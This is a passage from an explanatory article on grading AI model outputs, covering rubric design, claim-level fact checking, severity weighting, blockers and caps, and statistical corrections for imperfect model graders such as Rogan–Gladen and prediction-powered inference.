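The first branch scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and the whole tree scores (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.5. Counting the leaves equally would give 9/12 = 0.75, because the eight runs outnumber the other four leaves. In the tree, each run is worth 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24 of the total, and each result is worth 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. PaperBench also weights each requirement against the others under the same parent. Doubling the weight of the results branch would lower the total to (0.5 + 1 + 2 × 0)/4 = 0.375.

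The tree makes a big difference to the real rubrics, which have between 69 and 1,963 leaves. In the largest, 92% of the leaves are Execution leaves, so a simple count would mostly measure whether the runs had taken place. A tree also solves the problem in the rice rubric, where splitting an item gave it more influence, because a PaperBench requirement keeps the same share of the total when it is split into smaller ones beneath it.

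The rubrics don't specify exactly which requirements depend on which others, a limitation that Starace and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented tree, the eight runs earn full credit even though they used faulty training code.

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors checked it. This took many tens of hours per paper, spread over several weeks. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 12 hours to grade one submission, which would cost $1,200 at $100 an hour. Their model grader judges each leaf separately, which cost about $66 per submission at early 2025 prices, or roughly 16 cents a leaf. At $100 an hour, the 28 hours spent on each ResearchRubrics task would cost $2,800.

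A cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, doesn't run the code and grades only the Code Development leaves, for about $10 per submission. For OpenAI's o1 model, scores on this version correlated only 0.48 with scores on the full benchmark, so even with a detailed rubric, grading code without running it was a poor substitute for the full evaluation.

### Checking the claims an answer makes

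A grader can also score an answer on its factual claims instead of on the task's requirements. A model splits the answer into separate claims and checks each against a source. The score is usually precision, the share of claims that the source supports.

FActScore, from 2023, is an early example. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore splits a text into "atomic facts", each with a single piece of information, but its extraction method works only for biographies. *IUQ* (2026) describes an adapted version of the checking step, in which software fetches the Wikipedia article on the topic and finds the passages most similar to a claim, and a model then labels the claim correct or incorrect.

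SAFE (2024) uses web searches instead of a fixed source. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), it runs up to five rounds of Google searches for each fact, and a model decides whether the results support the fact, contradict it or are irrelevant.

Both answers about the rice could score 100% on such a check. Everything Answer A states is true, and the missing storage advice doesn't affect its score. Answer B's statements about bacteria and toxins are true too. Its dangerous sentence is an instruction, so a system that extracts factual claims may skip it.

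Graders use a claim list to check whether what an answer says is true. A rubric can also detect what the answer leaves out, but it misses false statements that its criteria don't cover, so long factual answers need both checks.

SAFE's developers tried to account for omissions with a measure called F1@K. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) points out that with precision alone, a model could raise its score by repeating one correct fact. F1@K therefore combines precision with recall, which here means the number of supported claims divided by K, the number a reader would want, up to a maximum of 1:

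F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If K is 5, an answer with one true claim has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1@K of 0.33. This penalizes short answers, but the score doesn't depend on which true claims an answer makes. Answer A could get full marks by adding three more facts about bacteria, without any advice on storage. VeriFact, a 2025 system that *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* also covers, goes further by building a set of reference facts that a long answer should include, which amounts to a rubric.

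Most other successors are designed to make claim checking more accurate or faster. VeriScore (2024) keeps only claims that a source could confirm or refute, and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two faster systems from 2025. VeriFastScore uses a small model trained to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text, skips the search when the model is already confident of the verdict, and collects longer passages as evidence instead of short search snippets.

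The size of the unit being graded also affects the result. *DeepFact* (2026), a system for checking research reports, gives one verdict per sentence. To compare it with older systems, the paper generally counts a sentence as unsupported if any claim in it is unsupported. A sentence with four supported claims and one unsupported claim would therefore fail, even though 80% of its claims are supported.

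*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) proposes replacing flat lists of facts with a more structured rubric, because flat lists can't represent order or grouping. For example, first-aid instructions could include every correct step in the wrong order and still pass each check.

### Rubrics written by models

Since expert time is the main cost of a task-specific rubric, researchers have tried having models write them. Starace and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models were good at summarizing papers but struggled to produce a reliable rubric from start to finish. Rubricon, which Tkachenko and colleagues published in October 2026, breaks the job into steps:

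1. Collect example answers to the task, five from a stronger model and three from a weaker one.
2. Have a model write five draft rubrics, grade the examples with each, and keep the draft that best separates the stronger model's answers from the weaker one's.
3. Add missing criteria. Some come from the rejected drafts and some from requirements in the task that the rubric doesn't cover. To find others, a model writes deliberately bad answers, as well as an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric, and another model looks for faults and omissions that the rubric has missed.
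4. Delete criteria that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy, and those that the weaker model passes clearly more often than the stronger one.
5. Repeat the additions and deletions.

Rubricon measures how well a criterion separates the two models by subtracting the weaker model's pass rate from the stronger one's. If four of the five stronger answers and one of the three weaker answers include the storage advice, the difference is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. Rubricon deletes a criterion if the difference is below −0.10. This rule removes many misguided criteria, but it may also remove a criterion that catches a mistake the stronger model often makes and the weaker one avoids.

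Tkachenko and colleagues used both these rubrics and expert ones to grade answers from eight other models, then measured how similarly the two kinds of rubric ranked them. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. Averaged over four benchmarks, the correlation was 0.36 for a single draft and 0.43 after two rounds of additions and deletions. The best competing method reached 0.39.

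With a correlation of 0.43, the two rubrics would typically rank about one in three pairs of answers in opposite orders. Some of that disagreement may come from the expert rubrics, since two experts wouldn't write identical ones either. But Rubricon used expert input on some tasks. Its highest correlation, 0.52, was on finance and law tasks for which it also received experts' step-by-step reasoning.

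Model-written rubrics are useful drafts but can't yet replace expert ones. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review them, and expect this to take far less time than writing a rubric from scratch. Sharma and colleagues avoided model drafts because of anchoring, the tendency of reviewers to accept what a draft contains and overlook what is missing. An expert can reduce that risk by listing the essential points before reading the draft.

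## Ways of making serious errors count for more

After listing the essential points of a good answer, an expert still has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose two models explain how a healthy adult should take the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen). The usual maximum is 4 grams in 24 hours. Each model makes ten claims, and the rubric has one criterion for each claim.

- **Answer A** makes nine true claims but gives the maximum as 12 grams a day, which could cause fatal liver damage.
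- **Answer B** gives the right maximum but gets three trivial details wrong: the year the drug went on sale, the spelling of a brand name and the name of the chemist who first made it.

With equal weights, A scores 9/10 = 0.9 and B scores 7/10 = 0.7, even though B is the better answer for someone who plans to take the tablets.

### Severity, importance and omissions

The dose here is important, meaning central to what the user asked, and an error in it is severe, meaning it could do great harm. Importance and severity don't always go together. If the user had asked only whether paracetamol or ibuprofen is better for a headache, the maximum dose would be a side issue, but a wrong figure would be just as dangerous. If a student asks when the drug went on sale, the year is the whole answer, but getting it wrong does little harm.

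A rubric's author can judge a criterion's importance in advance because it depends on the question, but the severity of an error depends on what the model writes. An answer that gives the maximum dose as 4.5 grams and one that gives it as 40 both fail the criterion "states that the maximum is 4 grams", and both lose the same number of points. To penalize the second answer more, the grader has to judge the error after reading the answer, or the author has to add another criterion for dangerous doses.

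An answer that gives no maximum fails the same criterion, but a reader who notices the gap can check the packet. A reader who sees "12 grams" has no reason to check. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction when grading software that converts scanned pages into text. If the software leaves out a value on a form but keeps its label, the score must fall by at least 5 points out of 100. A wrong value must lower the score by at least 10. But the benchmark also puts dropped paragraphs in the most serious class. An omission is less harmful than a false statement mainly when the reader can see that something is missing, and a reader is unlikely to notice that an answer lacks a warning about liver disease.

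### Points for each error

Translation researchers faced this problem before language models became common. Their Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework has people mark each error in a translation and label its type and severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, gave the errors these points:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major: a real error in translation or grammar | 5 |
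| Minor: a smaller imperfection | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Passage too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Neutral: a matter of taste | 0 |

The score is the sum of the points, so lower is better. Answer A has one major error and scores 5. Answer B has three minor errors and scores 3, so it correctly ranks above Answer A.

Errors of the same type can differ in severity. A misplaced quotation mark carries a penalty of 0.1, but leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" carries the full penalty of 5 because it changes the meaning.

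To choose the ratio, Freitag and colleagues fixed minor errors at 1 point and tried values from 1 to 10 for major ones. For each value, they resampled their data to see how stable the ranking of translation systems was. A weight of 5 best balanced the stability of the ranking with its ability to tell systems apart. That is a good reason to use 5 to rank translation systems, but it doesn't show that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

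Many versions of MQM also have a "critical" level. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because what counts as critical often depends on the context, and they expected raters to disagree about it in general translation. A critical level is easier to define for medical advice, where the context is known. Raters can disagree even without a critical level, as they did on Chinese-to-English translation, where the six professional raters' average scores ranged from 29% below the mean to 26% above it, although each had a similar share of the work.

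### The break-even ratio

A rubric can do the same thing with weights. As in PaperBench's tree, the score is then a weighted average of the verdicts. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) writes this as Σ (weight × verdict), with weights that add up to 1. Here are the two answers with different weights on the dose and a weight of 1 on each of the other nine claims:

| Weight of the dose | Answer A | Answer B |
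|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| 3 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 9/14 = 0.64 | 11/14 = 0.79 |

The scores are equal when the dose counts three times as much as a trivial claim, because B has three trivial errors. In general, one grave error outweighs *m* minor errors only if it has more than *m* times the weight of each. With a ratio of 5, six trivial errors would put B below A again, at 8/14 = 0.57.

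With a higher ratio, it takes more minor errors to outweigh a serious one, but enough of them still can. In a report with 100 claims, the dose would need a weight of more than 99 to outweigh errors in all the others, and that one claim would then make up more than half the total weight. Freitag and colleagues limited the problem by having raters mark at most five errors in each segment. Five minor errors count for 5 points, so within one segment they can equal a major error but not exceed it. The limit applies to each segment separately, so minor errors spread over several segments can still outweigh a major one.

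Adding up errors is reasonable when small faults accumulate. Thirty awkward phrases can make a news translation worse than one mistranslated word. Adding up errors fails when one error is so serious that good quality elsewhere can't make up for it.

### Negative weights

Some rubrics also list things an answer should not do and subtract points for them. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks based on requests to Perplexity's search service, has 3,934 criteria, of which 415 are negative. Its score is

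score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

with results below 0 raised to 0. "Meeting" a negative criterion means committing the fault it describes. Penalties are typically 10 to 25 points, but harmful medical content costs from 50 points up to 500 for dangerous recommendations.

Suppose each of the ten claims about paracetamol is worth 10 points and the rubric has a negative criterion for recommending an overdose. Answer A earns 90 points before the penalty, and Answer B earns 70.

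| Penalty for an overdose | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 70% |
| 25 | 65% | 70% |
| 50 | 40% | 70% |
| 500 | 0% | 70% |

The break-even penalty is 20 points, because adding the 10 points lost for not giving the correct dose makes 30, the same as three trivial errors. Some of *DRACO*'s usual penalties are above 20 and others are below it, so only the larger ones would put this pair in the right order. A negative criterion also distinguishes a false statement from an omission. An answer that gives no maximum dose loses 10 points, while one that recommends an overdose loses those 10 points plus the penalty.

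The penalties appear only in the numerator, so an answer gets no credit for avoiding a fault, and an empty answer scores 0. In *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about moral dilemmas, experts instead give each criterion a weight from −3 to +3, excluding 0. Positive weights measure how important a point is, from +1 for a "nice-to-have" detail to +3 for a point without which the answer is fundamentally flawed. Negative weights measure how serious an error is, with −3 for one that makes the answer actively harmful or destroys its reasoning.

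*MOREBENCH* describes a score of 100 for an answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 for the opposite. The equation printed in the paper doesn't give that range, but this one does:

score = (positive weights met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sum of the sizes of all weights)

If the dose has a weight of +3, the other nine claims +1 each, and recommending an overdose −3, answer A scores 9/15 = 0.60 and answer B scores (3 + 6 + 3)/15 = 0.80. An empty answer scores 3/15 = 0.20 because it doesn't recommend an overdose. With the same weights, *DRACO*'s formula gives 0.50 for A, 0.75 for B and 0 for the empty answer.

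The narrow scale limits how many points an answer can lose for a serious error. One *MOREBENCH* dilemma is about a Himalayan expedition where Alex, the strongest climber, shows signs of altitude sickness. Its rubric has 45 positive and 6 negative points. An answer that met every positive criterion but recommended leaving Alex behind with a colleague would lose 3 of the 51 points and score 94%. An answer that failed to identify Alex as the strongest climber would lose 2 points for that. The first penalty is only one and a half times the second, though few people would consider the two mistakes that close in seriousness.

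### Totals below zero

With a penalty of 500, Answer A scores 90 − 500 = −410 points, or −410%. A negative total means that, by the rubric's scoring, the user would have been better off without the answer. The exact number means little because it depends on the penalty the rubric's author chose.

Raising negative totals to 0 can hide the difference between a useless answer and one that is also harmful. *MOREBENCH* makes this objection to HealthBench, the medical benchmark, which also divides by positive weights only. Keeping negative totals, however, can let a single bad answer cancel much of the credit from good ones. If a model scores 90% on nine tasks and −410% on a tenth, its average is 81% when negative totals are raised to 0 and 40% when they are kept.

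Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, reused *DRACO*'s rubrics, kept the negative scores, and marked each criterion from 0 to 4 so that worse faults could lose more points. In their example, two positive criteria with weights 10 and 5 get marks of 4 and 2, which earns 50 of a possible 60 points. A fault with a weight of −10 gets a mark of 3, which subtracts 30 points, for a final score of 20/60, or 33.3%.

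The lower limit is better for a headline average because it stops an arbitrary penalty from dominating the result. But the evaluator should also report how many answers fell below zero before the limit was applied, because those answers could hurt someone.

### Blockers

A blocker is a criterion whose failure sets the whole score to zero. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, calls such criteria mandatory. If an answer meets all of them, its score is

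score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where *g* is the share of "good-to-have" criteria it meets and *i* the share of "ideal" ones. Make the correct dose mandatory, put B's three trivial errors in the "ideal" group and the other six claims in the "good-to-have" group. Answer A scores 0 and B scores 0.40 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.75. Even if B got all nine other claims wrong, it would still have 0.40. No number of minor errors can put it below A.

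*KWBench* defends this rule by arguing that some professional work is worthless or harmful if one essential part is wrong. A financial model with the wrong discount rate (the rate that converts future money into today's value) leads to bad decisions however well its author explains it, and partial credit would reward the fluent writing. Each mandatory criterion must also correspond to a specific failure with a real consequence. Experts who disagree about the ideal answer may still agree that a particular failure would be disastrous, so a blocker is easier to justify than a weight of 3 instead of 2.

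The drawback is that all failed answers get the same score. An answer with one dangerous dose gets zero, and so does an answer with a dangerous dose and nine other errors. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, uses blockers only for an answer's core conclusion, on the grounds that an answer with one miss would otherwise score the same as an answer with twenty. It gives partial credit for other details and separately reports whether an answer met every criterion. A and B both score 0 on that second measure. Making every criterion a blocker would have the same drawback as all-or-nothing scoring of code.

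Zeroes are especially unhelpful when most attempts fail. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 100 difficult programming tasks. Four earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so a pass-or-fail score would have made them look almost equal. With partial credit, those four scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and one was clearly ahead. Only 14 of the tasks use blockers, for conditions such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged. FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, also uses blockers.

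### Caps

A cap limits the score of an answer with a serious error without reducing it to zero. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculate the usual weighted score, then lower it to the cap, for example 0.6, if the answer fails an essential criterion. They call these criteria "blockers" and those that set the score to zero "gates". With equal weights and this cap, Answer A falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and Answer B stays at 0.7.

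The margin is small. If B had five trivial errors, it would score 0.5 and fall below A again, because the cap limits the dangerous answer's score but not the total deduction for trivial errors.

Doulcet and colleagues use a cap that depends on the number and severity of errors. The final score is the lower of two numbers: a measure of how much of the page the software got right, and the cap

cap = 1 − 0.10 × critical − 0.05 × major − min(0.15, 0.01 × minor)

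which can't go below zero. The last term means that minor errors together can lower the cap by no more than 15 points out of 100.

The first error at each level gets its full penalty regardless of page length, but later errors can count for less on long pages. For plain text, each critical or major error after the first at its level counts as 400 divided by the page's length in tokens, up to a maximum of 1. Minor errors always count in full. Five wrong numbers on a 1,200-token page therefore count as 1 + 4 × 400/1,200 = 2.33 critical errors, and the cap is 76.7 points. On a 300-token page, all five count in full and the cap is 50.

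If the first number is the plain share of correct claims, this cap leaves A and B in the wrong order. A has a cap of 0.90 and scores 0.90. B has a cap of 0.97, but its share of correct claims is only 0.70, so it scores 0.70. The first number has to take severity into account too. For forms and formatting, Doulcet and colleagues subtract 1 for a critical error, 0.5 for a major one and 0.2 for a minor one, each divided by the number of items plus 3:

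- Answer A: 1 − 1/13 = 0.92, which the cap lowers to **0.90**
- Answer B: 1 − 0.6/13 = **0.95**, which is below its cap of 0.97

The order is now right, but seven trivial errors would lower B to 0.89 and reverse the order. The limit on minor errors also applies only to the cap, and at 15 points it exceeds the 10 points for a single critical error.

To rule out a reversal, the best possible score with a grave error has to be lower than the worst possible score without one. A simple formula that does this is

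score = 1 − 0.5 (if there is a grave error) − min(0.4, 0.1 × minor errors)

Answers without a grave error score between 0.6 and 1, and answers with a grave error score between 0.1 and 0.5. Here A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.7. Unlike a blocker, this formula gives an answer whose only fault is the dose a higher score than one that also has several other errors. However, it stops counting minor errors after the fourth, and counting more of them would require deducting less for each.

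### Who chooses the numbers

The experts who write the criteria usually also choose the weights. For *DRACO*, 26 specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, drafted rubrics with help from a language model, and other experts reviewed them. In *MOREBENCH*, a second expert could suggest new weights and looked for similar criteria that together counted for too much. About 79% of its 23,018 criteria still had a weight of +2 or +3. When experts consider most of their criteria important, the weights do little to distinguish one criterion from another.

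Doulcet and colleagues first decided how many points each kind of error should cost, for example at least 10 for changing $4,200 to $4,700. They then planted these errors in correct outputs and had an AI coding agent revise the scoring rules until the scores fell by the intended amounts, with people reviewing the changes. On tables, adding the cap raised agreement with their targets from 50.0 to 87.8 out of 100. They measured this on the same test cases they had used to develop the rules, so the result shows that the formula can produce the penalties they chose, but not that it would do as well on new kinds of error.

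It also does not show that the policy is right. Doulcet and colleagues describe the policy as expert judgment rather than measurement, and they left 24 types of error out of the test because their severity depended on the use. For example, losing an underline is minor on most pages but major in an edited contract where underlining marks new text. Still, experts should find this method much easier than choosing weights directly. A doctor may not know whether an overdose deserves −50 or −500, but can say that an answer recommending an overdose should never score above 50%.

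Relying on a model grader's overall impression to account for severity is risky. When Doulcet and colleagues showed a small Claude model pairs of outputs that both contained errors, it preferred the one with the more severe error 29% of the time. They used a published prompt, asked for only one judgment per comparison, and left other models and prompt refinements to future work.

Because weights are a matter of judgment, *DRACO* also reports the unweighted share of criteria that each system satisfies. The overall pattern was similar, so the weights alone are less likely to have produced the ranking.

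### Padding

An average rises when an answer adds easy true statements. If Answer A included 40 more harmless facts about paracetamol, 49 of its 50 claims would be true and it would score 0.98, even though it still gave the same deadly dose. Its total of error points would stay at 5, as long as nobody divided that total by length. Blockers and caps based on the number of grave errors aren't affected either.

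A fixed list of criteria makes padding less effective, because extra facts count only if they meet a criterion. But a longer answer has more chances to meet one. To correct for this, *MOREBENCH* also reports each model's average score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by its average length in characters. When it graded models' written reasoning, the largest model came first in none of the five model families tested before this correction, and in four after it. The adjustment is crude because it halves the score of a model that averages 2,000 characters, even if every sentence is useful. Penalizing specific faults, such as irrelevant or repeated material, is fairer when the grader can identify them.

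### Questions to answer before choosing a scheme

- **Could one error make the answer worse than none?** If so, use a blocker or separate score ranges for that error. If not, adding up weighted errors is simpler and keeps more information.
- **How many minor errors would be as bad as one serious error?** The answer is the ratio of their weights. It should be checked against the longest answer the evaluation will include, where minor errors have the most room to add up.
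- **What should an empty answer score?** In most cases it should be zero, just as unchanged code should fail its tests. That rules out credit for merely avoiding faults.
- **Will the reader notice if something is missing?** A visible gap can cost less than a false statement. A missing warning may need the same penalty as a dangerous instruction.
- **Is the score for ranking models or for deciding whether to use an answer?** Ranking weak models requires partial credit. A decision about use needs a clear statement of whether the answer contains a serious error, and an average can't provide that.
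- **How reliably can the grader recognize the serious error?** With a blocker, one mistaken verdict can turn a perfect score into zero.

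## What an imperfect grader does to a score

A benchmark score averages hundreds of verdicts, but the grader's mistakes usually don't cancel out. Their effect on the score depends on the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts.

Suppose a share p of a model's outputs are right. The grader correctly passes p × TPR of all outputs and wrongly passes (1 − p) × FPR, so on average the observed pass rate is

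q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, three models would score as follows:

| True pass rate | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

The weakest model's score rises because the grader mistakenly accepts some of its many wrong outputs, while the strongest model's score falls because the grader rejects some of its many right ones. Since the formula can be written as q = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), the gap between any two models is multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.8 here. Statisticians call TPR − FPR Youden's J, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The grader that agreed with an expert on 85 of 100 outputs had a balanced accuracy of 0.64, so its J is 0.27. With that grader, a real improvement of 10 points would appear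 as less than 3 points.

Scores can shrink towards a value other than 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. This grader overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above.

### Correcting the score

If both error rates are known, solving the formula for p recovers the true rate:

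p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the strongest model, the corrected score is (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.8. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, introduced in epidemiology in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. To estimate the two rates for a model grader, people mark a sample of outputs.

Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any error in the inputs. If the difference is 0.8, an error of 2 points in the observed pass rate becomes 2.5 points. If it is 0.1, the same error becomes 20 points. When TPR equals FPR, the formula divides by zero. The grader then passes right and wrong outputs equally often, so its pass rate is the same however good the model is.

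The correction can also fail when there are too few human labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two error rates for a film catalog was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected results were negative.

### How a ranking flips

If the grader has the same error rates for two models, and its TPR is above its FPR, the better model still gets the higher score on average. The order can reverse when the error rates differ. Suppose model A writes terse answers that the grader tends to underrate, while B writes long, confident ones that it tends to trust:

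| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| TPR | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Observed pass rate** | **0.63** | **0.69** |
| Corrected with average rates (0.90 and 0.20) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Corrected with the model's own rates | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Using average error rates for both models makes the mistake worse, because the correction stretches a gap that already points the wrong way.

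Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large's grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The 95% confidence intervals for both estimates excluded zero. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. With separate error rates for each model, the correction gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to show which model was more accurate.

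Checking whether J differs between models can reveal this problem, but finding no clear difference doesn't rule it out. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference in J was within the margin of error, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

Even an accurate grader can reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and uses its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. A disagrees with the key on 5 questions and B on 15, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always happens on two-answer questions if the models are right wherever the grader is. They also show that a grader that agrees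 with the correct grades 85% of the time can misstate a score by up to 15 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, only a true gap of more than 30 points then guarantees the right order.

### Combining human and machine marks

Instead of estimating two error rates, an evaluator can measure how far the grader's pass rate is off on a small sample and subtract the difference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for any machine-learning system whose predictions stand in for expensive measurements. For a pass rate, the estimate is

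machine pass rate on the large set − (machine pass rate − human pass rate on the small set)

Suppose a model's true pass rate is 80%, and a model grader passes 74% of 2,000 outputs from that model. Experts mark another 200 outputs, chosen at random, and pass 160 (80%). The grader passes 146 of those 160 and 4 of the 40 that the experts fail, which is 150 of the 200 (75%). The grader's pass rate on this sample is 5 points below the experts', so the corrected estimate is 74% + 5% = 79%.

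The confidence interval has to include uncertainty about the grader as well as about the outputs. With n human-marked outputs and N others, the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (machine mark − human mark) / n + variance of machine mark / N)

which here is 1.96 × √(0.0875/200 + 0.192/2,000) = 0.045, or 4.5 points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine marks alone | 74% | ± 1.9 points |
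| 200 human marks alone | 80% | ± 5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 79% | ± 5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 79% | ± 4.5 points |

The machine marks alone give the narrowest interval, but that interval ends at 76% and doesn't contain the true rate. Marking more outputs by machine would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is hardly more precise than the human marks alone because it relies on two estimated error rates.

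Basic prediction-powered inference can do worse than human marks alone if the grader is poor. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) therefore add a weight, λ:

human pass rate on the small set + λ × (machine pass rate on the large set − machine pass rate on the small set)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and 0 ignores the grader. The software chooses the weight that makes the interval narrowest.

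In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used 10% of the votes to correct a model grader and calculated 90% intervals, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. In some comparisons, intervals from the grader's uncorrected marks never contained the true win rate. Rogan–Gladen intervals always did, but were 76 to 96 points wide on a 100-point scale. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time, as intended, and were 27 to 30 points wide.

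One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen formula, as Lee and colleagues show, is that it still works if the human marks come from a set with a different share of right outputs, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that case. But Fiedler's biology example shows that it is risky to assume error rates carry over from one model to another. It is safer to have people mark a fresh random sample of each model's outputs and use PPI++, which was also the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests.

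### How many human marks a grader can save

In the example, combining 200 human marks with 2,000 machine marks is as precise as about 300 human marks alone. More machine marks would help, but only up to a limit. If ρ is the correlation between human and machine marks, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can make the human marks worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, even with unlimited machine marks. For a grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the limit depends on how good the model is:

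| Model's true pass rate | Grader's agreement with experts | Most that each human mark can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90% | 2.8 marks |
| 0.80 | 90% | 2.1 marks |
| 0.90 | 90% | 1.6 marks |
| 0.95 | 90% | 1.3 marks |

The grader is equally accurate in every row, but it saves less as the model improves. Of 1,000 outputs from the best model, 50 are wrong. The grader fails 45 of these, along with 95 correct ones, so about two-thirds of the outputs it fails are correct.

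Dorner and colleagues' main theorem is that a grader can reduce the number of human marks needed by a factor of at most 2 if it agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades is right. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4. The theorem assumes pass-or-fail marks and a random sample of outputs for people to mark.

In their experiments, savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the factor remained below two when the grader was weaker than the model it graded. A grader can save more if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A task-specific rubric may make checking that easy, so the theorem is a greater concern for graders that rely on their own knowledge.

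Using a model grader sometimes saves no human marking. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena and found that, with the Rogan–Gladen correction, none was accurate enough to beat using all the human marks for direct grading. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

### Reporting machine-marked results

Researchers often show that a grader agrees well with people and then run significance tests on its raw scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that this produces too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a noisy grader's random errors hide its bias, whereas a very consistent grader can make even a small bias look statistically significant.

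Arawjo's software applies prediction-powered corrections to common significance tests and requires at least 15 human marks. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Under Dorner and colleagues' formula, each human mark would be worth at most 1.67 marks when ρ² is 0.4 and at most 1.25 when it is 0.2.

A report should state whether the scores are corrected and by what method, how many human marks the correction uses, and whether each model has its own set of marks. Fiedler also recommends giving the grader's error rates and J for each model, with confidence intervals. A grader that accepts all 20 right outputs in a sample could still reject as many as 14% of right outputs overall. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty when it corrects two experimental conditions separately.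 The resulting interval for their difference included zero, and the paper concludes that the result "cannot support a headline".

### Why more votes and criteria may not help

Suppose an answer meets 80% of its rubric's criteria, and the grader has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 on each one. The average score is 74%, which is 6 points too low, however long the rubric is. If the grader's mistakes are independent, going from 10 criteria to 100 reduces the typical scatter around that average from 9.5 points to 3.

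Suppose three graders vote on each criterion, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority vote is right about 90% of the time if they err independently, but only 80% of the time if they all err on the same outputs.

When the errors of k graders have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. However many graders join, this can't exceed 1/φ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the formula with nine models from seven developers. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2, and no number of similar models could have been worth more than 2.6.

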